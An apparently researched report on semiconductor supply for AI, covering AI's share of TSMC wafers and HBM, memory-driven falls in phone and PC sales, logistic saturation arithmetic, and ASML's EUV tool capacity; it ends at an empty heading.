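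The 12% is best read as a lower bound on AI's share of logic, because Epoch AI doesn't track Meta, Microsoft, Huawei or the smaller designers, and it leaves out the ordinary processors and network chips that every AI server needs. There is no newer figure, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components Documentation* lists only one release, which ends with the fourth quarter of 2025.

### From packaging to memory and logic

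The quarterly data show the bottleneck moving from packaging to memory. The four designers used 98% of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then expanded packaging quickly, and the designers' share of it settled between 83 and 86% for the rest of 2025. Their share of HBM rose from about two-thirds throughout 2024 to 97% at the end of 2025.

Epoch AI notes that manufacturers make HBM almost exclusively for AI, so the HBM figures do not show AI displacing other users. Much of the third that the four designers did not use in 2024 went to China, where companies stockpiled it before US export controls took effect. Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million stacks there that December. AI's share of HBM was therefore close to its limit before 2025 began, and the increase was in the American designers' part of it, which cannot rise by as much again.

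TSMC's advanced logic lines were busy, but mostly with chips for phones, PCs and other products, so AI designers could get more wafers by outbidding other customers instead of waiting for a new factory. A designer with 12% of output can double its supply by taking 14% of what everyone else uses, while one with 90% would gain only 11% by taking everything that remains.

AI chip designers could also afford to bid more for wafers. Epoch AI estimates that logic dies made up only 13% of the component cost of an AI chip at the end of 2025. If TSMC had doubled its wafer prices, the components would have cost 13% more. The increase would have been a much smaller share of the chip's selling price, which is several times the cost of its components.

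This easy growth depended on other customers having wafers to give up. In 2026 nearly every major AI chip moved to TSMC's N3 process at about the same time. Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPU v7 and Amazon's Trainium3 all use it, and AMD's MI350 already did. Chiam and colleagues expected N3 lines to run above their rated capacity in the second half of the year. They expected TSMC to be unable to add enough capacity for two years because it had no finished cleanroom space for more machines. They judged that logic had overtaken packaging as the main constraint, with memory next.

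Their view that packaging was also easing was at best half right. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in September that TSMC's 3nm and 2nm processes and its CoWoS packaging were all still in short supply, and that TSMC had given Amazon's chip unit more 3nm capacity.

### Why 12% and 60% do not conflict

The estimates differ in the wafers they cover, the year and the products they count as AI.

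| Production | Year | AI share | Counted as AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging | 2025 | 87% to over 90% | AI chips of four designers | Epoch AI |
| HBM, by value | 2025 | about 90% | AI chips of four designers | Epoch AI |
| Logic wafers, N3 and N5 families | 2025 | 10 to 12% | AI chips of four designers | Epoch AI |
| Logic wafers, N3 only | 2026 | just under 60% | All AI chips, plus server processors and network chips for AI | Chiam and colleagues |
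| Logic wafers, N3 only | 2027 (model) | 86% | As for 2026 | Chiam and colleagues |

In 2025 most AI chips were still made on N5, so AI's share of N3 was small. Moving them to N3 would have raised that share greatly even if AI had used no more wafers. SemiAnalysis estimates that TSMC shipped 385,000 N3 wafers in the last quarter of 2025, a rate of 1.54 million a year. The 400,000 wafers that AI chips used in 2025 would be 26% of that.

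The rest of the increase is mostly real. AI's 60% share of 1.54 million N3 wafers is about 920,000. Adding N5 output at its late-2025 rate of 2.3 million wafers a year gives a total of 3.84 million, so AI's N3 wafers alone would be 24% of the kind of production that Epoch AI measures. Blackwell chips, which use N5, were still expected to outsell Rubin in 2026. If AI chips on N5 used another 400,000 wafers, AI's total share would be about a third.

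This calculation is rough, and some of the rise from 12% to a third reflects the broader definition of AI. But it suggests that AI's use of advanced logic roughly tripled in a year, whereas Dean had assumed it would grow by a factor of 1.65. AI has been taking over other customers' share of wafers much faster than Dean forecast. If AI's share of N3 reaches 86% in 2027, it could then grow by a factor of only 1.16 before reaching 100%.

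The 86% figure overstates how much AI is pushing other products out. Phone makers had already planned to move their best chips to the newer N2 node, and that move raises AI's share of N3 even if phone makers lose no capacity overall. Some AI chips are also moving to N2, starting with the main compute dies of AMD's MI400. AI's share of N3 and N2 combined would be a better measure for 2027.

### Taking N3 wafers from phones

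Phone chips are the largest remaining use of N3 that AI chips might displace. Chiam and colleagues estimate that phone chips would take 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026, and calculate what AI chip designers could make with some of them.

| Share of phone wafers moved to AI | Wafers | Extra Rubin processors | or extra TPU v7 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 22,000 | about 0.1 million | about 0.3 million |
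| 25% | about 109,000 | about 0.7 million | about 1.5 million |

If each Rubin processor performs like six H100s, as Dean expected, 0.7 million of them equal about 4 million H100s. Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents in total by the end of 2025, so making Rubin processors from a quarter of one year's phone wafers would add about a fifth to that total.

The conversion looks conservative because it implies only about six Rubin processors per wafer. According to Dean's figures, each Rubin uses roughly 1,950 mm² of silicon. A 12-inch wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm², enough for 36 before any losses. The round edge and defective dies would reduce that number considerably, but probably not to six. SemiAnalysis may be including the N3 silicon in the server processors and network switches that go with each Rubin, or allowing for wafers that would arrive too late in the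 year to become finished chips.

The extra dies would also need packaging and memory. A Rubin processor carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, so 0.7 million of them would need about 1.6 billion gigabits, nearly 5% of the year's HBM demand on SemiAnalysis's figures. That isn't a large share, but suppliers are sold out, so the memory would have to be diverted from other AI chips.

Phone sales fell in 2026 by more than phone makers had planned for. The fall probably freed few N3 wafers, because N3 is used for the processors in iPhones and premium Android phones, and most of the lost sales were of cheap phones. Gangwar (2026), in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*, reports a December forecast by the market researcher IDC in which total phone shipments fall from 1.27 billion in 2025 to 953 million in 2027, a loss of about 314 million. Shipments of phones under $200 fall from 533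 million to 180 million, a loss of 353 million. Shipments of more expensive phones therefore rise slightly, though partly because higher prices push some models over the $200 line. To get wafers on the scale of the 25% scenario, AI chip designers would still have to outbid Apple and Qualcomm.

### Why HBM uses so much wafer area

Cheap phones do use memory, and memory makers can more easily move that capacity to AI. HBM is made of DRAM, the working memory in every phone and computer, but a gigabit of HBM takes about three times as much wafer area as a gigabit of ordinary DRAM. Thousands of vertical connections run through each die in the stack, and these connections and the wide interface circuits take up space that an ordinary chip would use for storage. Stacking also wastes good dies, because one bad layer can ruin all the others. If each layer succeeded 98% of the time, only 78% of 12-layer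 stacks would work.

Chiam and colleagues expect the ratio to approach four with HBM4, the generation that Rubin uses. Nvidia also wants each HBM4 connection to run at about 11 gigabits a second, a speed that suppliers struggle to reach at acceptable yields.

HBM could cause a general DRAM shortage despite its small share of bits, because each bit takes up more wafer area than in other DRAM. SemiAnalysis's figures imply that HBM accounts for about 9% of demand for DRAM bits in 2026. If HBM needs three times the area per bit, it takes about 22% of DRAM wafers, and if it needs four times, about 28%. HBM has also absorbed most of the industry's new DRAM wafer capacity, leaving little growth for other DRAM.

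AI also needs more ordinary memory. Nvidia's Vera server processor comes with 1,536 gigabytes, three times as much as its predecessor. According to Gangwar, IDC estimates that supply agreements and AI orders now take up about half of the available capacity for DRAM and for NAND flash, the chips that store files. AI's share is thus about half of all DRAM and NAND, but close to 100% of HBM alone.

Falling phone and PC sales free some of this capacity. In SemiAnalysis's model, a 10% cut in consumer devices frees 11 billion gigabits of DRAM, about 3% of demand, and a 25% cut frees 28 billion, or 7%. Chiam and colleagues put the larger amount at nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand, measured in bits. But if HBM takes three times as many wafers per bit as other DRAM, the freed wafers would make only about a quarter of the year's HBM, and only if suppliers had enough equipment to stack it.

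Suppliers also had less reason to switch from ordinary memory to HBM in 2026, because ordinary memory had become so expensive that they could earn as much from it as from HBM at existing contract prices, or more. AI chip designers would therefore have to pay extra to get more HBM. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives a 2027 price range for HBM4 of $3 to $5.50 per gigabit, from the market researcher TrendForce. At those prices, the memory in one Rubin processor would cost between about $6,900 and $12,700. By comparison, Epoch AI puts the manufacturing cost of an entire H200, Nvidia's leading chip of 2024, at $3,480. Price increases this large work against the long fall in the cost of computing.

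### Memory prices, phones and PCs

The memory that phone makers buy cost about 4.5 times as much in October 2026 as in the year before, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). Price rises had slowed by then, from 50 to 100% a quarter to a low double-digit percentage in the third quarter. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports that TrendForce forecasts rises of 10 to 15% for ordinary DRAM and 15 to 20% for NAND in the fourth quarter. TrendForce's quarterly forecasts for 2027 shrink to between zero and 5% by the second half and compound to a further rise of 8 to 31% over the year.

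The memory shortage was not easing, even though prices were rising more slowly. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reported in late October that manufacturers were restricting shipments, and that industry sources expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30 to 50% over the next two to three quarters. Total production is very unlikely to fall that far, so the figure presumably describes the supply left for buyers without long-term contracts. 蘇 (2026), in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*, reports that price bands in long-term contracts kept the price of some server memory from rising as fast as the market. Rationing and contract limits on prices therefore make recorded memory prices a weaker guide to scarcity.

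Cloud companies are paying much of the increase in memory prices. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory will take 47% of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while their total capital spending rises 98% in 2026 and 50% in 2027. These estimates imply that spending on everything except memory would fall by about 9% in 2027, which is hard to believe while logic and packaging are also scarce. Even if 68% is far too high, a good part of the growth in AI budgets is paying for higher memory prices and will not produce a matching increase in compute.

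Consumers are buying less. Phone shipments in the third quarter of 2026 were 22% lower than a year earlier, the largest fall IDC has recorded in any quarter. PC shipments fell 20.1%, to 62.7 million, although IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026) attributes part of that to sellers who had stocked up early in the year to beat the price rises. The full-year figures are a fairer measure. TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026) reports IDC's latest forecasts:

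| | 2026 | Change | 2027 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | 1.09 billion | −14% | 953 million | −12.6% |
| PCs | 255 million | −13.9% | 227 million | −11.2% |

In August, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026) forecast a worse 2026 than IDC now expects, but IDC has since cut its 2027 forecast by 72 million phones. It now expects shipments in 2027 to be 75% of their 2025 level. Counterpoint, a rival research firm, expects 81%, according to GeekRadar's *Why a 6% smartphone rebound would still leave shipments below 2025* (2026).

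The phone industry is losing little revenue. IDC expects the average phone to cost $682 in 2027, after rises of 28.7% and 16.5% in two years, and phone revenue to grow by 1.9% that year. Manufacturers are dropping their cheapest phones and keeping those whose buyers will pay for the memory. As cheap phones disappear, AI companies will find it harder to outbid the remaining buyers. IDC expects some relief in the second half of 2028, when new memory factories start up, but AI and server customers will probably get their first output.

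### Checking SemiAnalysis's model

SemiAnalysis sells the foundry, accelerator and memory models behind its figures, so outsiders can't rerun them. It also has a commercial interest in people believing that chips and information are scarce. But its clients make expensive decisions with these figures and would notice if they were persistently wrong.

Public data supports parts of SemiAnalysis's estimate. Epoch AI's N3 wafer counts for 2025, which it derives from TSMC's revenue, are 4 to 13% higher than SemiAnalysis's, close enough to support the total. The count of 437,000 phone wafers is also plausible, though it may be a little low. If a phone processor measures about 100 mm² and 85% of those made work, the wafers would yield roughly 240 million processors. IDC's figures imply about 254 million iPhones in 2026, some with older processors, and premium Android phones use N3 too. SemiAnalysis's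 March assumption that consumer device shipments would fall 10 to 15% in 2026 also matches IDC's December estimate of a fall of about 14% for both phones and PCs.

AI's share of N3 is harder to verify. TSMC publishes its revenue by node and by type of product, but not by both together, and its high-performance computing category includes PC processors as well as AI chips. Epoch AI could test the 60% figure directly if it extended its estimates to 2026, reported N3 separately and added server processors and network chips.

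If AI took 86% of N3 output in 2027 and total output stayed at 1.54 million wafers, non-AI production would have to fall from about 620,000 wafers to 220,000. Even if total output grew by a quarter, non-AI production would have to fall by more than half. Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek would then have to put most of their 2027 processors on N2 or keep selling chips made on older nodes, and phone teardowns would show which they had done.

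## The mathematics of saturation: logistic curves, shares and stocks

SemiAnalysis projects that AI will use 86% of N3 output in 2027. Because that share can't exceed 100%, growth in AI's use of wafers has to slow, either gradually or suddenly. Compute can keep growing afterwards, because chips improve and the installed stock builds up. Demand may also have a ceiling, but it is much harder to estimate.

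### The logistic equation

The usual model of growth towards a ceiling is the logistic equation, which the mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst published in 1838 to describe populations:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

N is the growing quantity, such as the number of wafers AI uses in a year, K is its ceiling, and r is the rate at which N would grow without a ceiling. The term in brackets is the unused fraction of the ceiling. While N is small, this fraction is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As N approaches K, growth slows toward zero, which gives the curve its S shape.

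At a constant pace, N would grow by a factor of e^(r(1 − N/K)) in a year. If N starts by doubling yearly, r is ln 2, or about 0.69, and growth slows as follows:

| N as a share of the ceiling | Pace of growth, per year | Actual growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.87 | 1.82 |
| 25% | 1.68 | 1.60 |
| 50% | 1.41 | 1.33 |
| 75% | 1.19 | 1.14 |
| 90% | 1.07 | 1.05 |

The last column is lower because growth keeps slowing during the year. At the halfway point, the yearly multiple is the square root of the starting one, so a quantity that at first quadrupled every year would be doubling.

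The ratio of used to unused capacity, N/(K − N), keeps growing at the initial rate along the whole curve. Here it doubles every year, so N takes 3.2 years to go from 10% of the ceiling to 50%, and another 3.2 to reach 90%. The yearly increase in N is largest when N is half of K, so an industry can be adding more capacity than ever after its growth rate has already fallen a long way.

### How long AI's share can keep rising

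Suppose that total advanced capacity grows 1.3 times a year and AI's use of it doubles. AI's share then grows 2/1.3, or 1.54, times a year, and the time it takes to reach 100% is:

years = ln(1 / starting share) / ln(growth of AI's use / growth of total capacity)

A share of 12%, roughly AI's part of advanced logic in 2025, takes 4.9 years to reach 100%. A share of 60%, the estimate for N3 alone in 2026, takes 1.2 years. From then on, AI's use can grow only 1.3 times a year. These are illustrations, not forecasts, and the result depends heavily on the assumed growth rates:

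| Growth per year: AI's use, total capacity | Years from 12% | Years from 33% | Years from 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.65, 1.15 (Dean's rates) | 5.9 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 2, 1.3 | 4.9 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| 3, 1.3 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.6 |

AI's use of advanced logic seems to have roughly tripled in 2026, to about a third of output. If total capacity grows 30% in the next year, AI's use could triple once more, taking its share to 77%, but it could not triple a second time.

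The same arithmetic applies to one company's share of AI chips. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) expects large AI companies to sustain compute growth in the near term by acquiring a larger share of the AI chip stock. If a company owned 20% of the stock and its share grew by a factor of 1.5 each year, it would own the entire stock in four years.

Other customers barely notice AI's rising share at first. Starting from 100 units of capacity, of which AI uses 12, the middle row of the table gives:

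| Year | Total capacity | AI | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 12 | 88 |
| 1 | 130 | 24 | 106 |
| 2 | 169 | 48 | 121 |
| 3 | 220 | 96 | 124 |
| 4 | 286 | 192 | 94 |

For nearly three years, other customers get more wafers even though AI's share more than triples. Their supply then shrinks by a quarter in one year and disappears in the next. If AI starts at 60%, other customers lose three-quarters of their wafers in the first year.

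Phone and PC makers would resist giving up their last wafers, so AI's growth would probably slow before its share reached 100%. A logistic curve can represent this slowdown. If AI's share starts at 12% and follows a logistic curve with the same initial growth rate, it passes 50% after 4.1 years instead of 3.3, and reaches 90% after 8.6 years instead of 4.7. The times in the first table are therefore the earliest possible for each pair of growth rates. The logistic curve is also only an assumption, and the takeover could be faster than it predicts because AI designers can pay far more for a wafer than most of their rivals.

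### What a full share does not stop

Once AI uses all suitable wafers, its compute still grows as chips improve. If FLOP/s per mm² rises 1.35-fold a year, as romeo estimates, yearly growth in the computing capacity of new chips would fall from 2.7-fold (2 × 1.35) to about 1.76-fold (1.3 × 1.35). Even if wafer output stopped growing, each year's chips would provide 1.35 times the compute of the previous year's, or 4.5 times as much after five years. If design gains don't make up for slowing density and the yearly gain drops to 1.2-fold, the five-year increase would be 2.5-fold.

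The installed stock also keeps growing when yearly output is flat, because each year's chips join those already running. In this example, output doubles for three years and then stays at 8 units. The last two columns assume owners retire every chip after five years.

| Year | Output | Stock, no retirement | Growth | Stock, five-year life | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | | 1 | |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3.00 | 3 | 3.00 |
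| 3 | 4 | 7 | 2.33 | 7 | 2.33 |
| 4 | 8 | 15 | 2.14 | 15 | 2.14 |
| 5 | 8 | 23 | 1.53 | 23 | 1.53 |
| 6 | 8 | 31 | 1.35 | 30 | 1.30 |
| 7 | 8 | 39 | 1.26 | 36 | 1.20 |
| 8 | 8 | 47 | 1.21 | 40 | 1.11 |
| 9 | 8 | 55 | 1.17 | 40 | 1.00 |

Developers train and run models on the stock of chips, so if annual production stopped growing, they would not feel the full effect for several years. Retirements remove few chips at first, because the oldest chips were made when output was small. Eventually retirements equal production, and the stock stops growing at one year's output multiplied by the life of a chip.

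*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), which projects how much computing could be available to run digital minds, applies this reasoning to the whole world. In its most conservative scenario, chip production stays constant, chips get neither better nor cheaper, and total compute levels off at about seven times annual output, which corresponds to an average working life of seven years. In a less conservative scenario, production capacity rises 25-fold over a decade and then levels off, while the performance of the best processors doubles six times in 15 years. If the doublings are evenly spaced, annual compute output still quadruples over the last five years, entirely because chips improve.

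When chips improve every year, retiring the oldest ones also removes a smaller share of total compute. With flat wafer output, a five-year life and chips that improve 1.35 times a year, the oldest fifth of the silicon provides only a tenth of the compute. The stock equals about three years of current output, compared with five if chips didn't improve, and it grows 1.35 times a year for as long as chips keep improving at that rate.

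A slowdown in demand would affect chipmakers much sooner than users. Suppose that in year 4 of the example, with a stock of 15 units, users decide that 30% more capacity is enough for the following year. They need only 4.5 new units, so chip sales fall by 44% even though capacity still grows by 30%.

### Why early data cannot fix the ceiling

AI's share of production has a known ceiling of 100%. Demand has no known ceiling, so a forecaster has to estimate K from past growth, and early growth contains almost no information about it. Two logistic curves that start at 1 and initially double every year, with ceilings of 100 and 1,000, reach 7.5 and 7.9 after three years. That 6% gap is smaller than the uncertainty in most estimates of AI chip numbers. The difference becomes obvious only after six years, when the curves reach 39 and 60.

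*Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) fitted logistic curves to artificial data whose true parameters were known. Data from the early and middle parts of the curve gave good estimates of the growth rate and starting value, better than those from the same number of points spread over the whole curve, but left an extremely wide range of plausible ceilings. *Beyond S-curves* (2022), a study of technology forecasting, likewise concludes that a curve fitted only to the beginning of growth is of little use.

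More data makes estimates of the ceiling much more accurate. *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) draws on some 40,000 simulated fits that Modis made with Alain Debecker. If the data cover half the curve and each point has an error of about 10%, the estimated ceiling is within 20% of the true one at 95% confidence. This assumes that growth is logistic, and a forecaster can't be sure in advance that the data cover half the curve. By the halfway point, growth has also slowed from 2 to 1.41 times a year, so the estimate gives only a late warning of saturation.

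Estimates of the ceiling tend to be too low. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, warns that a fitted S-curve flattens as early and as low as the procedure allows, and that noisy data make this worse. Modis tries to compensate by making several fits and keeping the one with the highest ceiling. Even so, one forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later, though Modis points out that this was within the expected error.

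### How forecasters misjudged mobile phones

Mobile phones are the best-known case of a ceiling set far too low. Time's *Shocker* reproduces a 1980 Motorola projection of 207,399 wireless phones in ten large US markets in 2000, though it is unclear whether this meant sales or subscribers. The whole country had 109 million users that year, over 500 times as many, and the larger area explains little of the difference. AT&T's projection of 900,000 US subscribers by the start of the twenty-first century, reported in *McCaw/AT&T History*, was also far too low.

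These forecasters had almost no data, but later ones did little better. Kelly (1996), in *Forecasting the mobile communications market*, compared forecasts published in 1991 and 1992 with what happened:

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 1.9 million subscribers in Europe to the digital standard GSM by 1995 | Over 7 million by mid-1995 |
| 11.5 to 20 million mobile subscribers in Europe by 2000 | Over 19 million by mid-1995 |
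| 100 million subscribers worldwide by 2000 | Probably over 75 million by the end of 1995 |
| Growth of 15% a year | 48.8% a year from 1991 to 1995 |

By 1995, forecasts for 2000 had risen to between 200 and 350 million mobile subscribers worldwide. RCR Wireless' *#TBT* reports that 412.7 million phones were sold in 2000 alone, 46% more than the year before. Some of those replaced older phones, but the forecasts were evidently still too low.

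A logistic fit would not have helped predict the ceiling on mobile phone subscriptions. Epoch AI estimates that adoption grew fastest between 1980 and 1987, when it doubled each year. Kelly's figures show 55 million subscribers at the end of 1994 and just under 80 million a year later. If the ratio of used to unused capacity doubled that year, the ceiling would be around 140 million. This estimate is also very sensitive to the end-1995 count. It would be 118 million if there were 75 million subscribers and 187 million if there were 85 million.

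The ceiling rose because the product and its users changed. Kelly describes how the market spread from car drivers and travelling professionals to households, as prices fell and new operators entered. Growth slowed, then picked up again from early 1993, for different reasons in different countries. In New Zealand, the cause was the shift from analogue to digital phones. In Hong Kong, shortages of network capacity and radio spectrum had held back subscriptions, and growth recovered when the shortages eased. Someone looking only at Hong Kong's subscriber numbers could have mistaken a limit on supply for a limit on demand.

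The same mistake is possible with AI chips. The computing capacity added each quarter grew roughly 6 times a year in 2023 but about 2.5 times a year from 2024. On a logistic curve that starts at 6 times a year, growth falls to 2.5 when output is about half its ceiling, so output could only double again. But output kept growing about 2.5 times a year through 2025, which would be impossible if it were already at half its ceiling. The early slowdown probably reflected a small starting base and scarce packaging, and it was weak evidence of how much compute buyers would eventually want.

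Mobile phones are an extreme example, chosen because they succeeded. Many products level off well below their makers' forecasts, so the errors in phone forecasts are not evidence that demand for AI will keep exceeding expectations.

### From PCs to smartphones to AI

When one product reaches its ceiling, another can begin a new S-curve. Modis finds that S-curves often follow one another this way, and calculates that the transition is smoothest when the new curve is 3% complete as the old one reaches 90%. Chip demand has loosely followed this pattern. PC shipments peaked around 2011 and smartphone shipments around 2016, and AI became the main source of growth in the 2020s.

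Both device markets saturated because most people need only one or two of each. While a market is growing, sales include first purchases as well as replacements. Once everyone who wants a phone has one, only the replacements remain. If a billion people each replace a phone every four years, sales settle at 250 million a year. IDC expects the device market to settle into a steady replacement cycle with modest growth.

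The sharp fall in phone and PC sales in 2026 has a different cause. Memory is in short supply, and AI, the newer source of demand, is taking components from phones and PCs. This is pushing their sales below the level that replacements alone would support.

The precedents support both sides of the argument about AI. The number of devices people buy levelled off, as sceptics expect AI demand to do. But total chip demand kept growing because a new use arrived before the old one had declined much, and the same could happen within AI if agents replace chatbots as the main source of growth. A new use may not arrive in time, though, and a chipmaker that builds factories for it may have to wait years for the demand.

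### How each limit affects prices

A limit on supply and a limit on demand can produce the same growth in chips but opposite movements in price. Suppose chip supply grows by a factor of 1.3 in a year and sellers set prices so that they sell every chip. The average price then rises by 54% if spending doubles and falls by 23% if spending stays flat.

The memory shortage looks like a supply limit, and it raised device prices too. IDC's *Higher ASPs, lower unit volumes* (2026) forecast in February that PC shipments would fall 11.3% that year while revenue rose 1.6%, which implies an average price about 15% higher. If buyers had only lost interest in PCs, sellers would probably have cut prices and revenue would have fallen with shipments.

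High prices pay for new factories, so a supply limit tends to ease without intervention. This happens slowly because a chip factory takes three to five years to build, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Low prices lead manufacturers to postpone factories, so a demand limit eventually slows supply growth too.

The delay can turn a shortage into a surplus, because factories ordered while spending is doubling may open after the doubling has stopped. Divergent Compute's *Jevons or DWDM?* compares this danger to the "dark fibre" of the years after 2000, the unused cables left over when telephone and internet companies built more capacity than customers needed. New equipment that let each cable carry far more traffic had made the surplus worse. Divergent Compute's test for AI is whether revenue grows faster than the capacity each dollar buys. If it doesn't, the paper argues,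 the industry will repeat the experience of fibre. The comparison is useful but imperfect, since a cable stays usable for decades while an AI chip loses most of its value in a few years, so a surplus of chips would clear sooner.

### Why demand for compute may not behave like demand for phones

A person rarely needs a second phone, but can use almost any amount of computing. Model providers measure use in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. The FinOps Foundation, an industry group focused on cloud computing costs, finds that token use does not rise in proportion to what users do. A single request can set off a long chain of reasoning or a team of agents. AT&T went from about 8 billion to 27 billion tokens a day after it introduced systems of several agents. Reading 27 billion tokens in a day would take about 170,000 people, each reading 250 words a minute for eight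 hours. The number of employees and their reading speed therefore don't limit such use.

Falling prices add to demand. A June article in Fortune (2026) cites analysts at the consultancy Bain, who found that the cost of tokens halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while consumption grew by 450%, to 5.5 times its earlier level. Spending on those tokens would then have risen to 2.75 times its earlier level. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, in which a resource becomes cheaper to use and total spending on it rises because people use so much more.

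The paradox requires a price elasticity above 1, meaning that a 1% fall in price raises use by more than 1%. Bain's figures would imply an elasticity of about 2.5 if price explained all the growth, but new models and new customers surely explain much of it. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates a short-run elasticity just above 1. At its preferred value of 1.11, halving the price would raise spending by only 8%. This estimate is probably too high for the whole market, because the paper compares sellers of the same open models, and some customers respond to a price cut by switching sellers without using more in total. Over several years the response could be larger, as companies find new uses for cheap tokens. The evidence so far suggests demand has grown mainly because models became more useful, and price cuts alone might not sustain that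 growth.

Budgets are the strongest reason to expect a ceiling anyway. One company in the June Fortune article capped AI spending at $1,500 a month per employee, and an Nvidia vice president said that one team's computing cost far more than its employees. Companies can pay such bills only if the work is worth more than it costs. Whole economies face the same constraint. A September article in Fortune (2026) puts AI capital spending at roughly 2% of GDP a year. If that spending doubled every year while GDP grew 5% a year, it would reach 10% of GDP in two and a half years. That would require either enormous AI revenue or deep cuts elsewhere, so AI spending cannot keep doubling for long.

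However, a budget limits dollars, not tokens or FLOP. An employee with a fixed allowance can use twice as many tokens when the price halves. The limit on budgets can also rise, because AI that earns more for its users justifies a larger budget.

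## Limits calculated from machines, factories and workers

However much buyers are willing to spend, chipmakers can produce only what their machines and staff allow. The calculations of how long AI's share can keep rising assumed total capacity grows by 15 or 30% a year. The actual rate depends on how fast ASML can build EUV tools, chipmakers can build and equip factories, and both can train people.

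### From EUV tools to gigawatts

In March 2026 Dylan Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, estimated how many EUV tools it takes to supply a gigawatt of AI data centres. Patel, who founded SemiAnalysis, counts EUV passes. In one pass, a tool exposes a whole wafer to print a single layer. An N3 wafer has about 70 printed layers, of which about 20 need EUV. A gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips needs:

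| Type of wafer | Wafers per gigawatt | EUV passes |
|---|---|---|
| N3 logic | 55,000 | 1.1 million |
| N5 logic | 6,000 | 0.9 million, together with DRAM |
| DRAM | 170,000 | (included above) |
| Total | 231,000 | about 2 million |

Even if each N5 wafer also takes 20 passes, DRAM accounts for nearly 0.8 million passes of the total, or between four and five per DRAM wafer. DRAM therefore takes about 40% of the EUV time.

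Patel assumes that a tool processes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

passes per tool per year = 75 × 8,760 hours × 0.9 ≈ 591,000

Dividing 2 million by 591,000 gives 3.4 tools per gigawatt, which Patel rounds up to 3.5. Chipmakers had 250 to 300 EUV tools at the start of 2026. Patel expected ASML to add 70 that year, 80 in 2027 and slightly more than 100 a year by 2030, for a total of about 700. If all of them made AI chips, they could supply 200 gigawatts of new chips a year. Patel puts the capacity added in America in 2026 at roughly 20 gigawatts.

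EUV tools are a small part of the cost of an AI data centre. At $300 to $400 million each, the 3.5 tools needed for a gigawatt cost about $1.2 billion, while the data centre itself costs about $50 billion. Because the tools last for years, they account for less than 1% of the cost of each gigawatt. AI companies could pay several times the current price without much effect on their budgets. Supply is limited by how many tools ASML can build.

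### ASML's newer plans

ASML has since raised its targets above Patel's. In July, ASML (2026) put its 2026 capacity at around 65 standard EUV tools, planned to increase it by 30% for 2027 and was studying another 30% increase for 2028. The table below compares Patel's path with ASML's plan, starting from Patel's 70 tools and from ASML's 65.

| | Patel | ASML's plan, base of 70 | ASML's plan, base of 65 |
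|---|---|---|---|
| Tools at end of 2025 | 275 | 275 | 275 |
| Added in 2026 | 70 | 70 | 65 |
| Added in 2027 | 80 | 91 | 85 |
| Added in 2028 | 87 | 118 | 110 |
| Added in 2029 | 93 | 118 | 110 |
| Added in 2030 | 100 | 118 | 110 |
| Tools at end of 2030 | about 705 | about 790 | about 755 |
| Gigawatts a year, all for AI | 200 | 225 | 215 |

All three columns start from the middle of Patel's range and assume that nobody retires a tool. Patel's figures for 2028 and 2029 are interpolated, and ASML's plan is held flat after 2028. The last column is the best guide because it uses ASML's own base.

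On that path, the world's stock of EUV tools grows by about 25% a year through 2028, which is closer to the 30% in the earlier examples than to Dean's 15%. Growth then slows to 17% by 2030. If ASML kept increasing deliveries by 30% a year until 2030, the stock would reach about 865 tools and the ceiling would reach 245 gigawatts. ASML would have to deliver about 185 tools in 2030 instead of 110, but the ceiling would be only 14% higher because most of the tools in use would be older.

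ASML may well exceed its planned output. Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that the company no longer expects that output to meet demand in 2027 or 2028, and is looking for ways to grow by more than 30% in 2028. Hsiao's *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint* (2026) says the planned increases rely on existing buildings. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) notes that ASML began building a second campus in Eindhoven in September. The campus will probably add few tools before the end of the decade.

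ASML can build more tools only if its suppliers also expand. Each tool makes extreme ultraviolet light by hitting falling droplets of tin with a laser, three times each. By Patel's count, about 18 mirrors direct that light, most of them from the German company Carl Zeiss. Raising output from 65 tools a year to 110 would therefore require about 2,000 nearly flawless mirrors a year, up from about 1,200. Patel says the supply chain includes more than ten thousand suppliers, and a delay at any critical one can hold up a finished tool.

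### Testing the ceiling

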